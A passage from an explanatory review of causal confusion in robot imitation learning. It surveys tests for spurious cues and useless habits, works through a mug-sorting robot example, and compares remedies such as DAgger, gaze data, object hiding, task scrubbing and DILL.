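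Pfrommer and colleagues tried the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a two-jointed arm. In both tasks, a mark in the corner of the picture showed the expert's previous action. The resulting policies did much better than plain clones, and nearly as well as policies trained with the mark covered by hand. On the arm, they still fell short of the policies trained with the mark covered, probably because the network that summarised the pictures had not fully separated the mark from the rest of the picture.

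The test needs no reward and no further questions to the expert. It does need many demonstrations, because each one, however long, supplies only one pair of values for each comparison.

### Checking for repetition

Wen and colleagues' predictability test compares how easily a clone's actions and the expert's actions can be predicted from their respective past actions. If the clone's are much easier to predict, that is a sign that it is copying its own past actions.

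The test requires rollouts but no list of suspect objects. It can raise a false alarm when a person's hand shakes, because a clone that averages out the shaking will be more predictable than the person even if it responds to everything it should. It can also miss reliance on other features of the past, which the repeated pictures of Chuang and colleagues test more directly.

### Maps of what matters in a picture

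A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. One way to make it is to blur each small region in turn and measure how much the output changes. A bright patch over the brake light would suggest that the network may have learned to rely on the light. Making the map requires only the network and some pictures, so it is an easy way to find cues worth testing.

The maps are easy to overinterpret. In the video game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, Atrey and colleagues found a map that highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the program had learned to aim at gaps. When they mirrored the wall, the highlight did not move with the gap. They also found 46 claims in 11 papers that used such maps to explain how a program behaved, only three of which had further experimental support.

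*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) suggests that even when an attribution map highlights a misleading background, it may not help people decide reliably whether to trust the model. A cue that nobody suspects is even harder to detect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a model had learned to associate a tag on medical images with one age group, but someone who looks only at images without the tag cannot see it highlighted.

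Maps are more useful when each input is a named number. Tien and colleagues used one such map to trace the reaching arm's spinning to the speed of a joint.

### Comparing one reward with another

A learned reward can be wrong even if a policy trained on it behaves well. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C. A program that has learned the order A, C, B will choose A. If A becomes unavailable, it will choose C, the worst outcome for the user.

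Their EPIC distance compares a learned reward function with a reference one without training a policy. It first removes differences that cannot change which behaviour is best, such as a bonus for entering a room that the program loses again on leaving. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of moves. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites.

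The moves used to compare two rewards can determine the result. For the robot that fed a patient, the true reward was −|y| and the learned one was roughly −y, where *y* is how far the spoon is in front of the mouth. If every move ends in front of the mouth, the correlation ρ is 1 and the distance between the rewards is 0. If the end points are spread evenly from 30 centimetres in front to 30 centimetres behind, ρ is 0 and the distance between the rewards is 0.71.

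Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

of the true reward. Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function and γ is the discount on later rewards. K is the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy makes a move and how often that move appears in the collection. If the collection leaves out the space behind the patient's head and the policy goes there, K is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

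The method also needs a reference reward, which seldom exists outside benchmarks. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is "sound". Two reward functions can be close because they agree about moves that never happen, yet rank the possible behaviours in opposite orders. This does not contradict the bound above, because rewards for impossible moves also increase ‖R‖.

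### Tracing a failure to its demonstrations

An engineer can also look for the demonstrations that caused a failure, rather than the cue. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a method, CUPID, that estimates this from rollouts. It marks each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in the run, it estimates how the action's probability would change if training gave a particular demonstration slightly more weight. It then multiplies each change by the mark for its run and adds up the results to show whether the demonstration helps or harms. The estimates come from the trained network's gradients, so engineers don't have to retrain the policy for each demonstration.

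In one test, a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The two motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each usually appeared with a particular background colour. Agia tested the policy in front of the white background, which had mostly appeared with horizontal pulls. The policy often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. It succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 attempts.

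CUPID identified the horizontal pulls in front of the white background as harmful. Removing half of the demonstrations based on its scores left more balanced data, and a policy trained on it succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts. With 25 attempts per policy, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A rival method, trained to distinguish moments in failed runs from those in successful ones, seemed to link failure to the stacked book instead of the background.

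A person still has to notice what the harmful demonstrations have in common, because the method does not identify the cue. It can work even if every run fails, but it needs enough runs to rank the demonstrations reliably, about 25 to 100 in Agia's experiments. Filtering also requires some exceptions in the data. If every horizontal pull had been in front of the white background and every vertical pull in front of the other background, no selection of demonstrations could have separated motion from colour.

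### Tests from the animal laboratory

Psychologists have tested useless habits by changing what follows them. When Skinner stopped feeding a pigeon that had developed a habit of hopping, it eventually almost stopped hopping. This suggests that food had been maintaining the habit, but animals also give up a useful response when it no longer brings a reward, so this test does not distinguish superstitions from skills.

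A stricter test makes the reward depend on not responding. If an animal keeps responding even though it loses food by doing so, something other than the reward must be driving the behaviour. The wall routine of Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons partly persisted under this rule.

Neither test would change a finished clone's behavior, because the clone receives no reward and has stopped learning. Developers can run an equivalent test on a model that is still being trained by reward. If the model makes useless searches, they can reward only the correct answers it reaches without searching and see whether the habit fades.

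One test for both people and machines is to leave out the suspect step, such as the bowler's twist, and see whether success becomes less frequent. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts with the step and 17 of 20 without it, the difference in success rates, called the contingency ΔP, is 0.05. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.20, so the step could still matter a good deal. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take more than 300 attempts of each kind. The measure of success must also include slow effects, such as poisoning from badly prepared manioc.

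### A worked case

Suppose a robot arm has to put chipped mugs in a bin and whole mugs on a shelf. It learns from ten demonstrations, five with each kind of mug. The policy receives a camera picture and the arm's last movement, and its error is low on two held-out recordings from the same day.

Three cues are suspect. A desk lamp was on in all five demonstrations with chipped mugs and off in the others. The handle pointed left on every chipped mug and on only one whole mug. The last movement usually resembles the next one. It makes sense to start with tests that need no robot, then run those that only need a switch flicked, and leave retraining until later.

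The engineer first tests whether the policy copies the last movement. She takes recorded moments when the operator changed direction, keeps the picture, and swaps in a different last movement from elsewhere in the recordings. The policy's choice hardly changes, so it is probably not copying that movement, at least in situations like those recorded.

Next she runs the policy on 20 mugs with the lamp off. Half the mugs are chipped, and half of each kind have their handles pointing left. The arm starts every time but puts all 20 mugs on the shelf. The policy may be relying on the lamp, or it may be unable to detect the chips. She switches the lamp on and repeats the test with the same mugs in the same positions. Now 18 of the 20 go into the bin, so the policy is sorting the mugs largely by whether the lamp is on.

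Turning the handles makes no difference in either condition, but the lamp may be outweighing the handle. She retrains the policy with the lamp hidden and the brightness of the pictures evened out, then runs the 20 mugs again. The retrained policy gets 14 right. All six errors are whole mugs with the handle on the left or chipped mugs with the handle on the right. When she changes only the direction of the handles on those six mugs, the arm puts them in the right place, which shows that the policy now relies on the handle instead of the lamp.

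She can check any later version by testing all eight combinations of chip, lamp and handle five times each. She had too few demonstrations for Pfrommer and colleagues' method. CUPID could not have separated the lamp from the chips, because no demonstration showed a chipped mug with the lamp off.

If the operator also tapped each mug on the table before lifting it, the arm will tap the mug in all 40 attempts. Only running the arm without the tap would show whether the tap matters. The table shows which faults each test can reveal.

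| Test | Superfluous action | Wrong cue | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out error | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Rollouts | Only if the action does harm | If the cue stops matching | If the goals call for different behaviour |
| Removing an input | No | Yes, unless another cue replaces it | Sometimes, for a learned reward |
| Changing one cue | No | Yes, if someone suspects it | Sometimes |
| LIBERO-Plus | No | Only for the changes it includes | Rarely |
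| Random starting states | No | Yes, with many demonstrations | No |
| Predictability of actions | No | Only copying of past actions | No |
| Saliency maps | No | Suggest what to test | Suggest what to test |
| EPIC distance | No | No | Yes, with a reference reward and broad coverage |
| Tracing demonstrations | Only if the action does harm | Yes, if the data contain exceptions | No |
| Withholding or reversing the reward | Only while the learner is still learning | No | No |
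| Omitting a step | Yes, with enough attempts | No | No |

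## What corrects the fault, and at what cost?

The engineer's ten demonstrations with mugs could not show whether the chip or the lamp mattered, because the two always varied together. Longer training on the same recordings would not have helped, because a remedy has to add information they lack. That information can come from the expert, new recordings, a designer's assumptions about what is irrelevant, or the results of the learner's own actions.

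### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the best-known remedy, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). A first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations. The program then repeats three steps:

1. The learner performs the task, and the program records the situations it reaches.
2. The expert gives the right action for each of these situations.
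3. The program adds the answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.

The expert can also share control during the first step. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy that acts as

βπ\* + (1 − β)π̂,

where π\* is the expert, π̂ is the learner and β is the expert's share, which can change from round to round.

In the invented minute of driving, the policy that reads the brake light makes two errors in 600 recorded frames, and the slow policy that watches the road makes three. Suppose the light-reading policy now drives for a minute and fails to brake for a pedestrian. The expert labels 30 of the new frames "brake", all with the light off. On the combined 1,200 frames, the light-reading policy makes 32 errors and the slow policy makes six, so training now favours the slow policy.

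DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game, with a person as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. A program can label any number of frames, but a person would have to label 600 for each minute of driving at ten frames a second. The person also has to judge each action without seeing its effect. The learner must be allowed to make mistakes, which rules out practising around real pedestrians.

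A variant called HG-DAgger reduces the work by having a person take over only when the robot is about to fail. Guo and colleagues used it to retrain the large model in their socket test, but the gain was small.

DAgger only breaks correlations that the learner's own behaviour can disturb, although Guo and colleagues call it a general remedy. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, its brake light stays off, so only the pedestrian can explain the expert's answer to brake. A robot that puts a mug in the wrong place, however, has no effect on the desk lamp. If somebody still switches the lamp on for every chipped mug, the lamp will predict the expert's answers as well as the chip does. DAgger also cannot remove an unnecessary action, because an expert who taps every mug will tell the robot to tap.

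### Recording where the expert looks

An eye tracker can collect information while the expert performs the task, so the expert doesn't have to answer questions afterwards. In *GABRIL*, a program makes a gaze map by drawing a blurred spot on each recorded picture around the point where the expert was looking, with fainter spots for where the expert looked just before and just after. Training then penalises the network for choosing a different action from the expert's, and also for any difference between the gaze map and a map of where the network's image features are most active. The finished policy runs without the eye tracker.

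The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. They tested the method on the ordinary games and on versions that showed the previous action in the picture. Averaged over the games, it scored 13 per cent higher than plain cloning on the ordinary versions and 27 per cent higher on the altered ones. (The 179 per cent in the paper's abstract compares the size of its improvement with that of other methods.)

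Training with gaze data only partly corrected the fault. With the previous action visible, the gaze-trained policy scored as well as plain cloning with that action hidden in just four of the 15 games. In a driving simulator, gaze raised the driving score by about 8 per cent on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. Tests on two games suggest that gaze data for a fifth of the recordings may provide much of the benefit.

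The method relies on experts looking only at what matters. A driver who glances at the dashboard would mark the brake light as relevant. Gaze also shows where the expert looked but not what they noticed there. The researchers say they did not design the method for the copycat problem, in which the misleading cue can come from the road itself.

### Pointing at the right object

Dai and colleagues have the teacher indicate which objects matter. Before demonstrating, the teacher sticks small markers on them, and a camera tracks the markers' positions. During the demonstration, the teacher also names objects aloud. A program finds these objects in the pictures and blacks out the rest. The policy learns from the blacked-out pictures, and part of its network must reproduce the marker positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full pictures, so the robot can later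 work without markers or speech.

In a simulated test, a robot learned to pick up a red block from the left or right of a table, the only places the block appeared in its 120 demonstrations. When the block was in the middle, the robot almost always succeeded, but with five other training methods it succeeded less than a fifth of the time.

Ten people then taught a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, each person recorded an average of about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or 9 with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained one policy on 15 ordinary demonstrations and another on 13 with the extra information, each set representing about seven minutes of teaching. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in about 40 per cent of trials, and the one trained with the extra information succeeded in over 77 per cent. Eight of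 the ten teachers had dealt with robots before, so complete beginners might find it harder to know what to mark.

A teacher who forgets to mention an important object removes it from the pictures. Marking an object also leaves all its features visible, even irrelevant ones. If the engineer marked the mugs, the program would black out the lamp but still show the handle's direction. Her policy had started relying on the handle's direction as soon as she hid the lamp.

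### Recording the missing cases

The engineer could instead record two more demonstrations. In one, a chipped mug with its handle on the right goes into the bin while the lamp is off. In the other, a whole mug with its handle on the left goes on the shelf while the lamp is on. Across all 12 demonstrations, sorting by the lamp would now give two errors, sorting by the handle three, and sorting by the chip none. This is probably the easiest remedy, though a network that has trouble detecting chips may still rely on the lamp despite the two errors.

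A few well-chosen recordings can also help pretrained models, as Xing and colleagues found when they added a third object filmed by both cameras. Gerigk and colleagues write that more data helps only when it adds the relevant variation.

Someone who does not know which cue to suspect can randomize whatever is easy to change, tossing one coin before each demonstration to decide whether the lamp is on, another to decide which way the handle points, and so on. Any correlation with these cues is then due to chance and will almost certainly not hold across ten or so demonstrations. This method does not remove correlations with things that nobody thought to vary.

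To find out whether tapping the mugs helps, the engineer needs attempts without the tap. If 60 of these succeed in a row, the failure rate without the tap is probably below 5 per cent. But a policy cloned from recordings with and without the tap would still tap some mugs, and one trained on failures that aren't labelled as failures would learn to imitate them. The engineer has to compare the results herself and then, if the tap doesn't help, train only on successful recordings without it.

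### Generating the missing cases

A computer can also produce variations that nobody filmed. In the system of Tong and colleagues, one program edits the first frame of a recording, changing, for example, the background or lighting. A video generator then redraws the remaining frames to match, keeping the original outlines so that the recorded movements should still fit.

They used the results to train a robot to fold clothes. With real recordings alone, it succeeded in 60 per cent of trials in familiar surroundings and 10 per cent in front of a new background. With an equal number of synthetic recordings added, it succeeded in 80 and 85 per cent. There were only 20 trials in each condition, so the improvement in familiar surroundings could be due to chance, but the improvement in front of the new background could not. The error on held-out recordings from familiar surroundings rose from 0.0021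 to 0.0036, so anyone who chose the policy with the lower error would have picked the worse one.

More synthetic data did not always help. Tong and colleagues gave each mixture a score that rises with fewer errors in changed scenes and falls with more errors in familiar ones. The score was 60.3 with two synthetic recordings for every real one, 36.6 with three and 53.9 with four. They describe the three-to-one mixture as the point where training breaks down, but the recovery at four to one makes a threshold less likely. A single bad training run could explain the dip equally well. Repeating the runs would take a lot of computing time, because each took about 50 hours on eight high-end processors.

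Generated recordings can also introduce new correlations, because they contain small flaws that real ones lack. Suppose the engineer uses a generator to switch off the lamp, but only in the recordings of chipped mugs. A faint blur left by the generator would then appear only with chipped mugs, and the policy could learn to put blurred mugs in the bin. She should generate recordings of both kinds of mug with the lamp on and with it off, and check that the generator has not smoothed away the chips.

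### Hiding objects and steering attention

Designers can also build assumptions about irrelevant features into the training method. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) proposed an early method of this kind, OREO, in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. A network first learns to assign each region of a picture one of a fixed set of codes, so that regions showing the same kind of object tend to share a code. While the policy trains, the program repeatedly picks codes at random and hides every region that has them. When it picks the brake light's code, it hides the whole light, whereas hiding scattered pixels would leave enough of the light to recognise.

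OREO requires no extra work from the expert and, unlike the mask search of de Haan and colleagues, no rollouts or further queries to the expert. In the comparison in *GABRIL*, it beat plain cloning by 13 per cent on the ordinary Atari games, as gaze did, but by only 11 per cent when the previous action was visible. OREO's random hiding forces a policy to learn several cues, but it doesn't teach the policy which cue to follow when they conflict. A policy that has learned to use the pedestrian when the light is hidden may still follow the light when both are visible.

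OREO also improved a method that infers rewards from demonstrations, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that such methods suffer from causal confusion too. However, that method calculates its rewards from a group of cloned policies, so the confusion may come only from those policies.

A more recent method relies on human judgement about what is relevant. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, had people mark the important regions in many robot recordings, then trained a small network on these to predict which parts of a picture matter for a given instruction. When a user fine-tunes a robot model, an added penalty pushes the model's attention towards those parts. This penalty conflicted with learning the right actions in more than half of the 20,000 training steps, so the program removed the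 conflicting part of each adjustment.

The model π0.5 was tested on five real-robot tasks after training on 300 demonstrations of each. With unfamiliar distractions, such as socks on the table, successes rose from 40 to 80 out of 150 attempts. In familiar scenes, they rose from 90 to 103. These are large gains, but the distractions were absent from the training scenes, so the model could not have learned to associate them with particular actions. The test therefore shows better resistance to clutter, which is not quite the same as correcting a false association.

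Directing attention may not be enough to correct the fault. Gerigk and colleagues tried penalising π0 for attending to images in the test where each task had its own camera position. The instruction came to dominate by an internal measure of influence, but π0 still attempted the wrong task in 68 per cent of trials when they swapped the cameras.

### Scrubbing out visual cues

Gerigk and colleagues had more success with a method they call task scrubbing, which resembles the adversary that Wen and colleagues used against copying. A small classifier is trained to predict the task from the model's image features, while the features are adjusted to make the classifier fail. Because the features keep changing, they become an unreliable guide to the task, and the model learns to rely on the instruction. The table shows the results with the widest gap between the cameras.

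| Model | Attempted the camera's usual task | Completed the instructed task | Success without swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The average for π0.5 combines two training runs in which scrubbing worked with a third in which the model still followed the camera about 90 per cent of the time. In the real-robot test with the coloured cups and the towel, scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success rate with swapped cues from 47.5 to 92.5 per cent.

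Scrubbing adds almost no computation, but someone has to set its strength for each model and setting. Gerigk and colleagues set it partly by checking performance with swapped cues, and they have no reliable way to set it with ordinary trials. A user who did not already suspect the camera could not tune the method this way and might get worse results.

The method also assumes that the instruction identifies the task. The engineer's robot always gets the same instruction, to sort the mugs, so the classifier would have nothing to guess. If she labelled the recordings "bin" and "shelf" instead, scrubbing would suppress information about the chip as well as the lamp.

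### Learning which changes do not matter

Kim and colleagues' method, DILL, gives the model examples of irrelevant changes. They take short clips from robot recordings and alter the viewpoint, background, camera settings or picture quality. One network learns to give similar codes to different versions of the same clip, so these codes should capture what is happening. Another learns to give similar codes to different clips altered in the same way, so these should capture how the scene looks. A penalty keeps the two kinds of code unrelated. The policy then learns to predict the first kind of code for the next few moments and to base its actions on the prediction.

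In the simulated swapped-camera test, DILL reduced the shortcut degree from 0.73 to 0.05 and raised success from 0 to 58 per cent. A version that predicted ordinary image features, which mix events with appearance, still had a shortcut degree of 0.65 and never succeeded, so predicting the future was not enough by itself.

Training on altered recordings was not enough either. On the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, a policy that cloned the same altered recordings averaged 38 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for DILL. Both scored about 82 per cent on the original tasks.

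Tests with a real robot cast some doubt on whether DILL needs to predict the future. With misleading colours and viewpoints, DILL followed the instruction in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the untreated model. A version of DILL that used the code for the present moment instead of the future did so in 83 per cent, and neither version attempted the wrong task. Predicting the future gave slightly better average results under other visual changes, but the differences were about as large as the margins of error.

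DILL's main drawback is the amount of data it needs before the user records anything. The two networks that produce the codes trained on almost 158,000 recordings. DILL also depends on its designers' list of irrelevant changes, which omits where objects start and how a particular demonstrator moves. It might therefore stop the mug robot from following the lamp but leave it following the handle. Kim and colleagues also warn that a background can be irrelevant in one task and important in another.

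### Practising for rewards

A robot can also start with a cloned policy and improve it through practice, with a reward for each success. If the lamp and the chips vary independently during practice, the robot will miss rewards by following the lamp.

Useless actions are harder to remove this way. A robot that taps every mug and succeeds gets no evidence that it could have succeeded without tapping. Even if it sometimes skips the tap, it gets the same reward either way, so chance can make the habit permanent, as it did for the learner that turned left or right. Methods that compare each reward with the usual reward reduce this risk, because an ordinary success changes the robot's behavior little.

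A penalty for wasted time would discourage the robot from tapping, but possibly only weakly. Suppose the robot succeeds nine times in ten, earns 1 for each success and loses 0.01 for the second that a tap takes. Chance failures change the reward far more than a tap does, so the robot would need about 7,200 attempts with the tap and 7,200 without it to detect the difference reliably.

Practice can also create new false associations, as when the language model learned to search the web whenever a question had an irrelevant label.

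Guo and colleagues tried practice with rewards in their socket test, using a method called HIL-SERL. They trained it on two hours of demonstrations, then let it practise on the real robot with a reward for success. It inserted the plug in only 1 of 30 attempts, compared with 6 for HG-DAgger and 16 for their own correction method. HIL-SERL may have been at a disadvantage, because the other two methods built on a large pretrained model and it apparently did not. The experiment counted only successes, so it cannot show whether practice removed or created useless movements.

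### Comparing the costs

| Remedy | Main cost | What someone has to know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Expert answers in every round | The learner's mistakes will break the correlation |
| Gaze | An eye tracker during demonstrations | Experts look only at what matters |
| Markers and speech | A little of the teacher's time | Which objects matter |
| Extra demonstrations | A few recordings | Which features to vary |
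| Synthetic recordings | Heavy computing | Which changes leave the action correct |
| Hiding whole objects | Slower training | The policy can manage when any one object is hidden |
| Steering attention | Many hand-marked pictures | Which regions matter |
| Task scrubbing | Task labels and careful tuning | The instruction identifies the task |
| DILL | A very large collection of recordings | Which visual changes are irrelevant |
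| Practice with rewards | Many attempts, including failures | How to measure success |

The methods also differ in who has to do the work. Someone else can mark the pictures or train DILL's networks once, and many users can then share the result. With the other methods, each user has to supply extra demonstrations or expert answers to DAgger's queries for every new task.

Guo and colleagues judged in November 2026 that nobody has shown a remedy for one form of causal confusion to work for another. This seems right for forms as different as a misleading camera position and a repeated action. Task scrubbing relies on an instruction that a self-driving car may not have. Chuang and colleagues separated the memory of past actions, but doing so does not stop a policy from following a lamp.

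The evidence is better for transfer between cues of the same general kind. Task scrubbing worked with camera positions, background colours and cup colours, in two simulators and on a real robot. With DILL, a real robot succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the untreated model, under moving backgrounds, cast shadows and clutter, none of which DILL's designers had included among the altered clips.

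An engineer who faces several forms of the fault could combine remedies, but their benefits may overlap. On the Atari games that showed the previous action, gaze alone improved on cloning by 27 per cent, OREO alone by 11 per cent, and the two together by 29 per cent.
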